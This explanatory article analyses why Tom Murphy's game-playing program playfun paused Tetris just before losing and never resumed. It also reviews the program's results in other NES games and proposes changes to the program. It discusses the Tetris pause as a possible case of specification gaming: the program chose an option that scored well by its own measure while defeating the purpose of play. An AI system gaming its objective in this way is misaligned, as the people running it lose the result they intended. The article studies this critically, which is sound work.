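Learnfun ignores everything before the first button press, but that doesn't always exclude Start. Bubble Bobble requires two presses to begin, so the second one gets into the motifs, and Tetris has several screens of menus. Even a single press can get in, because a person usually holds a button for more than one frame and learnfun processes the remaining frames. Tom 7 suggested editing the recording so that the first press lasts only one frame, but he made this optional and let users decide whether it was cheating.

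A motif records button presses but not where in the game the player made them, so playfun can insert a Start press from a menu into the middle of play. Even a motif that occurs only once in a 4,000-frame recording initially has about a 1 in 400 chance of being chosen each time playfun picks one. Filling 40 futures of average length takes about 1,700 picks, so the futures would contain about four copies of that motif at any time. This gives playfun regular opportunities to pause the game, but most of the futures would contain no second Start press to resume it.

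Tom 7 found pausing annoying in most games, and thought that a program that paused a lot probably had "no idea what it's doing". But he noted that pausing sometimes improved the play. Playfun has to commit to 10 frames in every round, even if all its options are bad, and those frames do no harm while the game is paused. Meanwhile it replaces its worst futures with new ones, and in Bubble Bobble it sometimes resumed play after finding a good one.

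## Why did the program pause Tetris and leave it paused?

In Tetris, pausing never led to better play, because playfun did not resume the game. In the run Murphy describes, playfun took several seconds to begin a game because it kept entering the menu and backing out to the title screen.

Once the game began, the pieces fell more or less naturally, which Murphy attributed to the game dropping them by itself. He called the placement "worse than random", and the program completed no lines. As the screen filled up, he noticed a tiny amount of play that resembled Tetris, and thought that some of the simulated futures probably now included the end of the game. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, playfun paused it and left it paused, which Murphy called the run's "only cleverness".

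He attributes the bad stacking to the few points earned by placing a piece, but for the pause he says only that death was imminent. He did not list the Tetris objectives or report how they scored playfun's options at the end, so any fuller explanation has to be reconstructed from the game's code and the way playfun chooses its moves. Some of that reconstruction is well supported, but some is guesswork.

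### What a piece does to the game's memory

Hobbyists have taken this game apart in detail. Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/RAM map* lists what many of the addresses hold, and *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, an article by a programmer who built a much better Tetris player, prints long stretches of the game's code with comments. Between them they give this picture:

| Address | Contents | When a piece lands | When the game is lost |
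|---|---|---|---|
| 0x001A | Pieces chosen since power-on | Rises by 1 | Keeps its value, even in the next game |
| 0x03F0 to 0x03FD | A tally for each of the seven shapes | One tally rises by 1 as the next piece arrives | Presumably returns to 0 in the next game |
| 0x0050 to 0x0051 | Completed lines | Rises only if the piece completes a line | Returns to 0 in the next game |
| 0x0053 to 0x0055 | Score | May rise a little, or a lot for a line | Returns to 0 in the next game |
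| 0x0400 to 0x04C7 | The 200 visible cells of the board | Normally, four cells fall from 239 to between 123 and 125 | All 200 cells change to 79 |
| 0x00B1 to 0x00B2 | Frame counter | Rises on every frame regardless | Goes on rising |

The count of pieces and the tallies go up by the same amount whether a piece fits into a gap or lands on top of a tower. Learnfun looks for values like these, which rise repeatedly during a game and don't fall. The board is nearly useless to learnfun because an empty cell holds a higher number than a full one. Building a neat stack makes those bytes go down, and they go up again only when a completed line disappears.

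Murphy's guess about points is partly right. According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, a piece that completes no line earns nothing for landing. The small rewards come from soft drops, in which the player holds Down to make a piece fall faster, and the game gives them only if the drop is long enough and ends with the piece landing. Murphy inferred that the score was among the objectives because some objectives jumped on his graph whenever he placed a piece. But the count of pieces jumps with every piece placed, so it fits the graph at least as well.

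The score would have been a poor guide even where it did count. At the lowest level, clearing one line earns 40 points and clearing four at once earns 1,200, while an ordinary soft drop earns at most 19. Murphy's simplest scoring rule checks only whether an objective rose, not by how much. If the final version of playfun kept that rule, one point from a soft drop counted as much as 1,200 points from four lines.

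Playfun had a reason to press Down because pieces fall slowly. At level 0, a piece falls one row every 48 frames, so it needs about 900 frames to land on an empty board. The longest future is 800 frames, so for roughly the first 100 frames after a piece appears on an empty board, no future is long enough for it to land without help. After that, only the longest futures include the landing until the piece is well on its way down. With Down held, a piece falls a row every two frames and lands in about 40. Futures that happened to contain a lot of Down would bring in more pieces and sometimes a few points.

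This might even explain why the program played worse than random. The game ignores Left and Right while the player is pressing Down, so a program that often presses Down will drop many pieces where they appear, in the middle of the board. Every piece appears lying flat, at most two rows high, so ten or so dropped straight down can reach the top of the 20 visible rows while most of the board is still empty. Murphy doesn't say that the pieces piled up this way, so this explanation would need checking against his video.

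His recording didn't help much either. Judging by his graph, he spent the first fifth of it choosing menu options. Each tenth of the recording produced three orderings, so about six of the Tetris orderings came from parts where no piece landed.

### What keeps running during a pause

Once per frame, the console interrupts whatever the game is doing and runs a short routine. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* prints the routine's code, which adds 1 to the two-byte frame counter, advances the game's random number by one step and reads the controller.

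The routine that reads the controller has to keep running during a pause, or the game would never notice the second press of Start. Players have found other signs that it does. They can release a direction button and press it again while the game is paused, which lets them move a piece faster than the game normally allows. In *Pause Manipulation Showcase*, trapmix21 (2021) picks the coming pieces by pausing for the right number of frames, which works only if the random number keeps changing during the pause. Since the same routine advances the frame counter, the counter almost certainly keeps rising too.

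It is less clear whether the music advances while Tetris is paused. Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/ROM map* describes one routine as sound code that the game appears to call on every frame, but a sound routine can run without advancing the music. Murphy believed that the position in the music advanced during pauses in Bubble Bobble, though that game has different code.

The frame counter could explain the objectives that rise smoothly throughout Murphy's Tetris graph, and it may also have contributed to the dithering at the menu. According to Data Crystal, the game sets the counter's high byte to 0 whenever the title screen appears. That byte is 0 for the first four seconds anyway, so backing out of the menu in that time would not lower the objective.

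The clock ticks at the same rate whether the game is paused, running or lost, so it can't explain why the program paused. After a loss, the game uses the clock to time the closing animation. The count of pieces would be a reason to keep playing, because it stands still during a pause but rises if play continues, even if the next piece loses the game.

Some of playfun's objectives must therefore have done worse in the futures where the game kept running.

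### What falls when the game ends

After the pile reaches the top, a game of Tetris continues until a new piece appears on squares that are already full, fails to move out of the way, and lands there. At level 0, this happens less than a second after the piece appears.

The game then draws a curtain down the board, one row every four frames, by writing the number 79 into every cell. Empty cells held 239 and full ones held 123 to 125, so all 200 bytes decrease in value. The curtain covers the whole board within about two and a half seconds, including the delay before it starts. Many futures that reach the end of the game would be long enough to include this.

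The curtain lowers an objective only if the objective includes cells of the board and those cells come before any byte that rose. The values of cells fall too often during play for a cell to come first in an ordering learned from the whole recording. But a cell could come first in an ordering learned from one tenth of it. If Murphy completed a line in that stretch, some cells went from full to empty, and a few may not have filled again before the stretch ended. If one of those cells came first, the curtain would lower the objective even if the counters after it rose.

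The other source of losses is the next game. Unless the player has at least 30,000 points, the game waits behind the curtain for Start, and the score and number of lines keep their final values. If a future contains further presses of Start at the right moments, a new game begins and both numbers return to zero, as presumably do the tallies. Any objective that begins with one of these values would drop. Since playfun's motifs included Start, some futures could have restarted the game this way.

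Both kinds of loss do occur in the game, but how much each contributed depends on the orderings that learnfun produced, and it is uncertain exactly when a new game clears each number. Losing would even have registered as a gain in a few bytes. For example, the byte for the current phase of play is at most 8 while pieces are falling and landing, and changes to 10 for the curtain.

### How pausing came out ahead

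Suppose, with made-up numbers, that objectives tracking the clock add 1 to the result of every trial, objectives tracking pieces add 3 when pieces land, and objectives that fall when the game is lost subtract 6. A trial then scores 4 if the game goes on safely, 1 if it is paused, and −2 if it is lost. Suppose also that 38 of the 40 futures contain no press of Start and the other two contain one each.

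Playfun scores a move by adding up the positive results and ignoring the negative ones:

| Situation | Move | After each of the 38 futures without Start | After each of the 2 futures with Start | Move's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, no danger | Keep playing | Game goes on: 4 | Game pauses: 1 | 154 |
| Running, no danger | Press Start | Game stays paused: 1 | Game resumes: 4 | 46 |
| Running, about to lose | Keep playing | Game is lost: −2 | Game pauses in time: 1 | 2 |
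| Running, about to lose | Press Start | Game stays paused: 1 | Game resumes and is lost: −2 | 38 |
| Paused, about to lose | Press nothing | Game stays paused: 1 | Game resumes and is lost: −2 | 38 |
| Paused, about to lose | Press Start | Game is lost: −2 | Game pauses again in time: 1 | 2 |

In the safe position, playing scores much higher than pausing, which is why playfun didn't spend the whole game on the pause screen. Close to the end of the game, pausing scores higher. Once the game is paused, staying paused still scores higher than resuming play, so playfun leaves it paused.

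Playfun prefers pausing to losing only because some objectives fall when the game ends and the clock rises while nothing is happening. Without the clock's contribution, a paused trial comes to 0. A lost trial comes to −3, but playfun counts negative results as 0 when it scores a move, so pausing and losing tie. Without the objectives that fall, a lost trial comes to 4, so playfun keeps playing until it loses.

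The example also suggests why the pause came so late. If the futures' target lengths are evenly spread between 50 and 800 frames, about a third of the futures end before a loss that is 300 frames away, so they don't include it. With these numbers, playing on scores higher than pausing as long as ten or more of the 38 futures end before the loss. Pausing would start to score higher at some point between three and five seconds before the loss. The real figures were certainly different, but any similar set would put the pause near the end of the game.

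The way playfun keeps and discards futures also helps it pause the game and leave it paused. When a loss is close, futures that contain a well-timed press of Start score better than the rest after most moves, so playfun keeps them and copies the best. Each round moves the press 10 frames closer to the present, until it becomes part of a candidate move. When playfun commits to that move, all the copies lose the press, because they had it in the same place. What remains of them is mostly free of Start, which keeps the game paused. From then on, futures containing Start score badly and playfun discards them.

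Early in the pause, playfun could also escape by backtracking to when it was placing the last pieces of the pile. But it could backtrack just a limited distance. Once the pause had lasted several hundred frames, backtracking only took playfun to an earlier moment of the same pause, where the pile was just as high.

Waiting didn't improve the position either. A longer pause changes the random number, so it can change later pieces, but the game has already chosen the next piece and shows it on the screen. If that piece cannot get onto the board, changing the later ones doesn't help.

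### Why this differs from a reward for surviving

People who know reinforcement learning tend to explain the pause as the result of a reward for staying alive. In their account, the program gets a point for every step until it loses. Over many games, it learns to press Start, because a paused game can't be lost and the points keep adding up without limit.

Playfun compares the memory at the end of a future with the memory at the start of the round, and it keeps no running total of rewards. Under the simplest scoring rule, an objective therefore counts once whether it rises for 50 frames or 800. Surviving an extra minute adds nothing to any score, because no future lasts that long.

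A reward for survival discourages dying because it stops accumulating when the player dies. The Tetris clock, however, keeps counting after a loss, so a lost future gains as many frames as a paused future of the same length. The whole difference between them has to come from the bytes whose values fall.

A closer comparison is with a program that is penalized for losing and looks only a few seconds ahead. It too would pause at the last moment and have no reason to resume. But the person who wrote that penalty would have decided that losing is bad, whereas learnfun and playfun were given no rule about losing. If the reconstruction is right, their penalty was a by-product of how the programmers of Tetris implemented the game-over curtain and the start of a new game.

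### What a rerun would decide

The emulator repeats a game exactly, so this question can be tested directly. Someone with Murphy's Tetris recording, or a new one that leads to a similar pause, could restore the game to the moment before playfun pressed Start and rerun that round's 1,600 trials. For each trial, they would note which objectives rose, which fell, and which address decided each comparison.

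If the curtain caused the decisive falls, they would be at addresses between 0x0400 and 0x04C7 and would appear even in futures where the program never presses Start. If the restart caused them, they would be at the addresses of the score, the lines and the tallies, and would appear only in futures where the program presses Start after the loss. Both could have contributed, or the falls could have come from bytes that neither hobbyist map explains.

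The experimenter could then switch off every objective that rises during a pause and run the round again. If the clock made pausing score better than an unavoidable loss, as described above, that advantage should disappear.

Playfun might have paused the game at that moment by luck, since it presses Start now and then anyway, as it did in the menus. Luck is a weaker explanation for the game staying paused, because playfun makes a new decision every 10 frames and any of them could have included Start. Murphy reports a single run, which can't show how often playfun would pause at the end, and the program might sometimes lose instead. Repeated runs from the start of the game, each with different random choices, would test whether the pause was luck.

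### "It learned to pause forever to avoid losing"

Retellings usually reduce the episode to a single sentence, and Murphy encouraged this a little by ending his account of the run with the remark that "the only winning move is not to play". The line comes from the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer plays out one nuclear war after another, learns that nobody can win, and gives up on nuclear war. Murphy's joke suggests a kind of understanding that playfun did not have.

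Playfun found the pause by trying button presses on the emulator at that point in that game, so "learned" is the least accurate word for what it did. Experience changes only how often it uses each motif, and nothing it did in this run would make it stack more carefully or pause sooner in another. Any learning happened mostly in learnfun, before the run began.

Playfun did pause the game on screen, but it did not need a byte indicating that the game was paused. Start was just one of the buttons in its motifs, and playfun chose it because the memory states that followed scored better than the alternatives.

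The evidence doesn't show that playfun would have left Tetris paused forever. Murphy says that the program didn't unpause the game, but that can only cover the time until he stopped the run, and he doesn't say how long the pause lasted. Playfun repeatedly chose to wait another 10 frames, and it never looked more than 800 frames ahead. About 18 minutes after the title screen appeared, the frame counter would overflow and reset to zero. In futures that included the overflow, pausing would lose part of its advantage over losing the game, and playfun might well press Start. Reaching that point would take about 65 hours of computing at the speed Murphy reports.

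Whether the program paused "to avoid losing" is the hardest part to judge. The timing supports that explanation, and so does the reconstruction, in which the prospect of a lost game tips the choice. If Tetris had no ending, playfun would have had no basis for choosing the pause. But the program had no measure of losing, only a collection of orderings, some of which probably fell when the game wrote 79 all over the board or reset the score to zero. In a game that marked defeat by raising those numbers, the same program would have played towards defeat.

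Playfun's search scored a paused game above the continuations it tried, because those soon reached the end of the game.

### Specification gaming, or a bad objective and a short search?

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, includes the Tetris pause in her widely used list of specification gaming examples. There is a good case for including it, because it has the usual marks of specification gaming. Pausing was the best choice by the program's own measure, since some of the numbers kept rising during the pause and none of the important ones fell, but no player would consider it playing. The program also did it with a button that the player had used for something else, and Murphy had not planned for that.

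The argument against is that a system that games its objective normally scores well on it, and playfun was doing badly. In the worked example above, a pause scores 46 in a safe position and ordinary play scores 154. The real objectives probably ranked them the same way, since a pause stops every count of pieces and points. Pausing became the program's best option only after it had ruined its position.

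On this view, the important failure happened while the pieces were piling up. The objectives rewarded good and bad placements equally, and the futures playfun searched were too short to show the difference. Completing a line from an empty board takes at least three well-placed pieces, and at level 0 playfun could fit three pieces into a future only by holding Down for much of it. Random motifs would rarely put them in the right columns. By the time the end of the game appeared in the futures, playfun could do little to save the game.

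Tetris offers a much clearer way for the objective to fail, because a program could score highly by its own measure while hardly playing. If nobody presses a button at the title screen for about 21 seconds, the game starts a demonstration with about 80 seconds of recorded play. According to *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, the demonstration uses the same code as a real game and twice clears four lines at once. A program that only watches the score and the lines in memory could let the demonstration increase them. It could do better by pressing Start during the animation for one of those clears and then beginning a game, because a bug credits the lines and points to the new player when the first piece lands. Nothing in Murphy's account suggests that playfun found this, and from a fresh title screen the demonstration begins too late for an 800-frame future to reach it.

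So the label fits the final decision better than the run as a whole. When playfun pressed Start, it chose an option that satisfied its measure and defeated the purpose. But the pause didn't deprive Murphy of anything he still had a chance of getting, because without a Start button the program would have lost the game about a second later, with the same pile and no lines cleared.

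## How did the method do in the other games?

Tetris was one of seven games in Murphy's paper and produced one of the worst results. The other six included Adventure Island, in which the program cleared several levels, and Color a Dinosaur, which a player can neither win nor lose. Murphy developed both programs on Super Mario Bros. and used the settings he had tuned there for the rest. For each game, he made one short recording of his own play and reports the result of the program's first run. He had already corrected a mistake in how learnfun weighted its objectives, so that mistake did not cause the failures in these runs.

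The second column of this table is partly guesswork, because Murphy did not identify the numbers in his objectives.

| Game | What probably rose | What else mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | Mario's position, the level number | Keeping his lives | Finishes 1-1 every time and 1-2 in each of about three tries, then runs out of lives in 1-3 |
| Adventure Island | The hero's position | Staying out of holes | Clears several levels and dies in a cave |
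| Pac-Man | The score | Getting to distant dots | Dies on the first level with 13 dots left |
| The Karate Kid | Perhaps a count of fights won | Lowering the opponent's health | Loses to the last opponent in the opening tournament |
| Bubble Bobble | Perhaps the score and the level number | Killing every monster in a cave | Reaches level 5, where Murphy stopped the run |
| Color a Dinosaur | Perhaps only counters | Nothing | Colours two dinosaurs, more or less at random |

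### Where moving right or scoring was enough

Adventure Island is a game much like Super Mario Bros., in which the hero, Master Higgins, runs to the right and throws or rides whatever he finds in eggs. Murphy supposed that the useful objectives were similar to Mario's, and the game has fewer obstacles. People find it hard because it is fast, but playfun can take as long as it needs for each move. Once Higgins had a weapon, playfun aimed at enemies that were not yet on the screen, which it could do because its futures had already run the game past the moment when those enemies appeared. Destructoid, a games site that covered Murphy's video, thought the program seemed to be a natural at Adventure Island. Higgins lost his last life by jumping into a skull with fireballs swirling round it.

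In Super Mario Bros., the search also produced some very narrow escapes. Mario bounced off one Goomba and rose towards the feet of another, which would normally kill him. But the game counts any contact with an enemy as a stomp if Mario is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. Mario had just started to fall when they touched, so he bounced again, up to a platform he could not otherwise have reached. On the forum, Noxxa also noticed Mario jumping off a wall. Playfun exploited bugs in the game, but this was not specification gaming, because it got Mario further, as Murphy wanted.

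Murphy did not expect Mario to finish the whole game, even with improvements to the program. Worlds 7-4 and 8-4 contain puzzles that a player cannot solve by running to the right and avoiding obstacles. He says he and other children needed a magazine's help to solve them.

Pac-Man suits the method in a different way. The player guides Pac-Man round a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Every dot adds to the score and there is no time limit, so Murphy thought that a program that planned well could probably finish the game with the score as its only objective. Playfun was very good at avoiding the ghosts. Pac-Man chased them down corridors and turned straight towards them, and they changed direction just before he reached them. A little under two minutes in, he slipped into a narrow gap between two ghosts, touched the wall and came out unharmed. Playfun had already tried the move on the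 emulator, so it didn't need the luck that a person would have needed to survive.

Pac-Man was much less efficient at eating dots. He often left nearby dots alone and turned round in the middle of corridors, which Murphy found hard to explain. The way playfun scores moves may be responsible. If it checks only whether an objective rose, as in the simplest rule Murphy describes, a future in which Pac-Man eats one dot scores the same as one in which he eats ten. While dots are plentiful, he eats at least one in most futures whatever he does next, so the move toward the nearest dot scores little better than the others.

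### Deaths that cost little

In World 1-3, Mario first died by jumping into a pit soon after the level began. He had some success in later attempts, but he kept killing himself until he had no lives left. Murphy thought the level needed so much jumping that playfun would probably have to keep more futures to get through it. He also suspected that Higgins jumped into holes for the same reason as Mario: the objectives fell only slightly when the character died, and the other futures were no better.

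Bubble Bobble gave a clearer example. The player controls Bub, a small dinosaur who traps monsters in bubbles and pops them, and clearing a cave takes him to the next one. Bub wasted several lives early on. Murphy explains that the game brings him back so quickly that dying looks like a fast way to get to the corner. He calls this a common theme in games where the player reappears after a short delay.

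Bub returns so soon that many of playfun's futures would have included his return. In those futures, Bub was alive in a different part of the cave, which the objectives did not rank as much of a loss.

The number of lives should have discouraged dying, but learnfun is poorly suited to picking it up. The player seldom dies in a recording of good play, so the number mostly stays the same, and learnfun leaves out bytes that never change. A death lowers the number, which normally rules it out as well. The number can qualify if it rises, such as when the player earns an extra life or the game first sets it. A recording of good play therefore contains very little information about how bad it is to die.

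Bub did become careful once he was down to his last life. The same thing apparently happened in Gradius, a game about a spaceship under heavy fire, which Murphy showed in a later video. Scimeca reports in *‘Playfun’ is an artificial intelligence that kicks butt at old Nintendo games* that the program killed itself whenever bullets trapped it, until it had one life left, and then played very well. Scimeca suggests that it then understood what was at stake. A simpler explanation is that losing an ordinary life doesn't change the score or the level number, while losing the last one ends the game, and starting again usually resets both. Playfun's objectives would then fall sharply, when earlier deaths had barely lowered them.

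Master Higgins treated his health in a similar way. He bumped into rocks until his health was almost gone, and only then took care. The pattern does not always hold, since Higgins still jumped into the skull on his last life and Mario lost all of his lives in World 1-3. Murphy did not look into the difference. The delay before the numbers fall may vary between games, and sometimes every future the method tried may have been bad.

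On the forum, another member, Nach, was unimpressed by Murphy's results because BisqBot, an older program, had got several worlds into Super Mario Bros. Patashu answered that BisqBot's creator had to specify that moving right, collecting power-ups and taking warp pipes were good and that dying was bad. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing death, because BisqBot also relied on other knowledge of the game.

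### A number that had to go down

The Karate Kid begins with a tournament against four opponents, and Murphy's recording covers the first two fights. To win a fight, the player has to lower the opponent's health. An objective can reward only increases in memory values, so playfun got no direct credit for landing a punch. If an objective included the opponent's health, a punch could even lower that objective's value.

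As one would expect, Daniel, the player's character, sometimes faced away from his opponent, threw punches and kicks when nobody was near, and did little to avoid being hit. Yet he beat the early opponents and reached the final, two fights beyond the last one in Murphy's recording. In the final, both fighters reached zero health at the same time, but the game awards ties to the opponent, so it returned to the title screen.

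Murphy doesn't explain how Daniel won any fights without an objective for hurting people. Winning may raise some other number, such as the number of the current fight. Playfun could then find a win if one of its futures happened to include enough punches to finish the opponent within about 13 seconds. That would be fairly likely against weak fighters but much less likely against the strongest, because playfun would get no credit for the blows that bring a win closer. This explanation fits the result, but Daniel could also have beaten easy opponents by plain button-mashing.

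Daniel also used up his Crane Kicks, a limited supply of powerful attacks, on the first people he met. A limited supply is hard for learnfun for the same reason lives are. If Murphy saved his kicks in the recording, the count stayed the same and tightness excluded it, and if he used them, the count fell. Neither recording would give playfun an objective that rewards saving one for the final.

The recording was also very short for the way learnfun samples memory. It had 1,644 frames, so taking every 1,000th frame leaves just two memories. Any byte that happened to be higher in the second than in the first could begin an ordering. The ten orderings that learnfun makes from these samples are therefore each based on only two moments.

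### The last 13 dots

Playfun did well on Pac-Man's first level until few dots were left. Eventually Pac-Man got so far from them that none of playfun's futures took him near one, and he ran into the ghosts. Murphy's explanation is that Pac-Man had nothing else to seek out. The score also doesn't change when Pac-Man loses a life, so once no future reached a dot, playfun had no scoring incentive to avoid a ghost.

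The objective was good here, but the search was at fault. Pac-Man could probably have reached the remaining dots in less than 13 seconds by a direct route, but playfun builds its futures from randomly chosen motifs, which rarely follow one. The longest future contains 80 motifs. If each motif sent Pac-Man left or right along a corridor with equal probability, he would finish, on average, only about seven motifs' travel from where he began, or little more than a second away. This estimate is rough, because a real maze has walls and turns and a player's habits are less random, but it agrees with Murphy's description of Pac-Man vibrating in empty corridors.

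This weakness doesn't show in a full maze, because almost any wandering leads to a dot. Playfun ate the dots that were easy to reach and so gradually produced a position that its search could not handle.

### Coins on a ledge

In World 1-2, Mario first has to get past a low overhang, where enemies come out just as he arrives. Random play usually kills him there. Playfun found several solutions: waiting, kicking turtles in from the left to clear the way, and jumping so that Mario hit his head on the ceiling and landed on a turtle. The tactics were good enough that Murphy used this spot to judge whether the search was working.

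Mario kept getting stuck just beyond it, on the ledge with four coins. Destructoid quotes Murphy saying in his video that Mario "loves this little spot right here, which is a dead end". Greed seems an obvious explanation, because the coins bring points straight away and leaving means dropping back down towards the enemies.

More searching didn't help. While Murphy was travelling, he left the program running with 50 futures instead of 40 and many more alternatives for backtracking. Over about a thousand hours of processor time, Mario kept reaching the ledge, collecting the coins and running out of time until he had lost all his lives. The program then started the game again and got back to the same ledge.

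After Murphy corrected the weights, Mario still jumped up to the ledge for the coins, but he jumped down almost immediately and carried on. The coins were as attractive as before, so they explain why he went up but cannot have been enough to keep him there. The faulty weights better explain why he had stayed.

Some older versions of the program had also got past the ledge, probably by luck, but then got stuck at a small pit or jumped straight into an enemy.

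### A game with nothing to win

In Color a Dinosaur, the player chooses colours and fills in parts of a picture. Murphy could find no objective in it for a person, let alone for a program. Playfun coloured parts of two dinosaurs, seemingly at random.

It is hard to call this a failure, because there is no wrong way to colour a dinosaur. But learnfun doesn't test whether a game has a goal. It looks for bytes that rise during a recording, which can include a counter or a number used in drawing the picture. The resulting objectives get positive weights, as in any other game, and playfun uses just as many hours of computing to raise them. The procedure can't distinguish this game from one with a real goal that the objectives missed.

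### The pause that worked

Of the method's successes, Bubble Bobble surprised Murphy most. Mario makes progress by moving right, and Pac-Man gets points every few steps, but Bub moves around a single screen and has to trap monsters before he gets anything for them. At first he hid in the bottom left corner. Later he jumped all over the cave, bounced on his own bubbles and popped monsters the moment he trapped them, sometimes while facing away. Murphy hadn't known this was possible. His recording stopped at the beginning of level 4, but Bub survived that level and reached level 5.

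Bub began pausing when he was on his last life and in danger. In one case he stayed paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds of game time. Then he resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession.

The pause gave playfun time to search. A thousand frames is about 100 rounds of its main loop, which would have taken about an hour to compute at the speed Murphy reports. Playfun replaces 12 of its futures in each round, so it would have tried about 1,200 replacements while the monsters stood still.

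Murphy writes that Bub waited until one good future came along at random. If playfun adds up a move's gains over all 40 futures, as his description suggests, one good future may not have been enough. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trial adds 1 to the move's score if the game stays paused, 8 if Bub resumes and kills monsters, and nothing if he resumes and dies. One future begins with Start and then the inputs that kill the monsters, and the other 39 contain no Start.

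Waiting then scores 40, because the game stays paused whichever future comes next. Pressing Start scores only 8, because the other 39 futures get Bub killed. Playfun therefore waits, and it loses the good plan because it has already removed the Start press from that future. If six of the futures were copies of the good one, pressing Start would score 48 and playfun would resume the game.

Playfun can make those copies in time if it finds the good future before that future's Start press reaches the front. After most moves, a future that leads to dead monsters will score far better than one that stays paused, so playfun makes seven altered copies of it in the next round. Most of the copies keep the first half unchanged, including the Start press if it falls in that half. By the time the press becomes a candidate move, several futures can contain the same plan.

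In Tetris, playfun could also search while the game was paused, but any future that resumed play soon ended in a loss, and copying futures could not produce one that scored better than waiting. Bub was in trouble but could still fight his way out, and the reward for doing so came within a few seconds. The outcomes differed because of the positions, since playfun applied the same scoring to both. Its objectives did not distinguish pausing to search from pausing to give up.

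Some of the pausing in Bubble Bobble was less productive. Murphy stopped the run on level 5, so we don't know how much further Bub would have gone. He stopped partly because the run was "getting pretty pausey" and partly because he wanted to try other games before the conference deadline.

### One run of each game

Every 16 seconds of play took an hour to compute, so Murphy could not repeat his experiments often. A single run cannot show whether Pac-Man usually leaves a few dots or whether Bub usually reaches level 5, because playfun chooses many of its inputs at random. Only the first two levels of Super Mario Bros. have results from repeated runs, and Murphy had spent weeks adjusting the program to that game.

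Because he used the same settings for every game, the successes elsewhere are more impressive, but the failures are harder to interpret. Forty futures of up to 800 frames may suit Mario but be too few or too short for Pac-Man, so a bad result may come from the settings rather than from the idea that winning means numbers going up.

Murphy also did not run a player that pressed random motifs without any objectives. That comparison would matter most for Bubble Bobble and The Karate Kid, where it is unclear what the objectives measured. Getting further than the recording is a weak test in both games, because Murphy stopped each recording after a short time and could presumably have played further.

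Murphy continued the project after the paper. In *TASBOT* (Tom 7, 2013), the notes he distributed with the code nine days later, he wrote that playfun "more or less works" for "easy" games like Super Mario Bros., and he kept that wording in August. He was more confident in the abstract for his Strange Loop talk, where he claimed that the approach works on "dozens of games without modification", though he also promised some new results that are "hilariously bad". He did not list the games, so the claim depends on what he counts as working.

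The program did badly in The Legend of Zelda, an adventure game. Scimeca calls the result an epic failure and blames the lack of a score like the one in Gradius, although he also says, wrongly, that Murphy defined winning for each game by hand. The missing score could well have hurt the program, but the program also did badly in Tetris, which has a score.

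## Which changes would have prevented these failures?

Murphy's paper ends with a list of changes to try, several of which relate to the pause or to the failures in the other games. It reports no runs with any of them, so their effects can only be inferred from how learnfun and playfun work. The simplest change, which he disliked, is to forbid the Start button.

### Forbidding Start

Playfun could not have paused Tetris if a user had deleted Start and Select from every motif. Deleting Start alone would not have been enough, because some of playfun's mutations swap the two buttons. The user would also have had to begin the run from a saved state with play already under way, because getting through the game's menus requires Start.

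With Start banned, playfun would still stack the pieces just as badly. While the pile was growing, pausing probably scored far below playing on, so a ban would mostly remove an option that playfun was already rejecting. In the made-up numbers used earlier to explain the pause, a trial is worth 4 if pieces land and the game goes on safely. Without Start, all 40 futures would give 4 after either a good or a bad placement, for a total of 160 each. Close to defeat, every future would end in a loss, so every move would score 0 and playfun would have no reason to prefer one over another.

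The game would then end and wait for the Start button, which playfun couldn't press, so the run would still finish on a motionless screen.

Banning Start might even make playfun slightly worse at avoiding a loss. One of the two suspected reasons why losing scored badly is that a new game resets the score and the line count. Without Start, no future could begin a new game, so only the curtain could lower the objectives.

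Murphy wrote that he didn't "feel good about simply blacklisting" the pause button, because pausing in Bubble Bobble gave playfun time to find a way out. A ban would also build in the kind of knowledge about games that he was trying to do without.

### Skipping a turn, or going further back

As an alternative, Murphy suggested letting playfun skip a turn. It would commit to no button presses in that round, but would still discard its worst futures and make new ones. This would give Bub the main benefit of pausing without using Start, so banning that button would do less harm. Skipping is not quite equivalent to pausing, because the game's counters advance during a pause but don't change when playfun skips. A pause can therefore change the timing of what follows, and Murphy thought Bub was exploiting this.

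In a hopeless Tetris position, playfun could get stuck skipping turns. A trial that begins with a skipped turn is 10 frames shorter than one that begins with an ordinary move, so a few more trials would end before the loss. If playfun scored both kinds of trial the same way, skipping would score slightly higher. Playfun would then be in the same position in the next round and could skip again. The recording would stop growing while the computer kept working. A limit on consecutive skips would prevent this, but it would add another arbitrary constant to a program that Murphy already thought had too many.

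Murphy also wanted playfun to backtrack further when it was in trouble, and to keep going back until it found a good future. One possible measure of trouble was what he called improvability, the fraction of alternative inputs for the recent past that would have scored better than the ones playfun used. He found that states with improvability above 30 per cent tended to be bad and those below 5 per cent tended to be good, but playfun did not yet use the measure.

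Longer backtracking could return Tetris to a point before the pile became hopeless, and Pac-Man to a point when dots were still within reach. In Pac-Man this might be enough, because the score is a good objective. In Tetris, playfun would evaluate the replacement moves by the same objectives as before. It might fit in a few more pieces, but those objectives would favor complete lines no more than they did before. Each attempt would also take a lot of computation, since playfun already tries up to about 220 replacements when it backtracks.

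### Letting bytes fall

The obvious remedy for the failure in The Karate Kid is to let an objective reward a fall in the opponent's health. Murphy proposed attaching a comparison rule to each address in an ordering. One rule would rank higher values above lower ones, as now, and another would do the reverse. A third would read the byte as a signed number, so that 255 means −1. He believed Super Mario Bros. stores Mario's velocity this way. Under the existing rule, a change from −1 to 0 counts as a fall from 255 to 0.

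With these rules, learnfun could produce an ordering that put the number of the current fight first and then rewarded a fall in the opponent's health, so playfun would get credit for each punch that landed. But if Daniel also took blows in the recording, learnfun could just as well reward a fall in his own health. In Super Mario Bros., the digits of the countdown clock would give playfun new credit for waiting.

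Rewarding decreases in memory values might make playfun worse at Tetris. A full cell of the board holds a lower number than an empty one, so some objectives would reward filling cells, whether or not the pieces fitted together. They would also reward the curtain, which lowers every cell further. A signed comparison has a similar effect on empty cells, because it reads their value of 239 as −17. If enough objectives rose when the curtain came down, playfun would be less likely to pause and might select moves that lose the game.

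Murphy called this "a great avenue" but worried about overfitting, meaning that learnfun would mistake coincidences in the recording for real patterns. He noted that with more rules, most short sequences "can be explained in one way or another".

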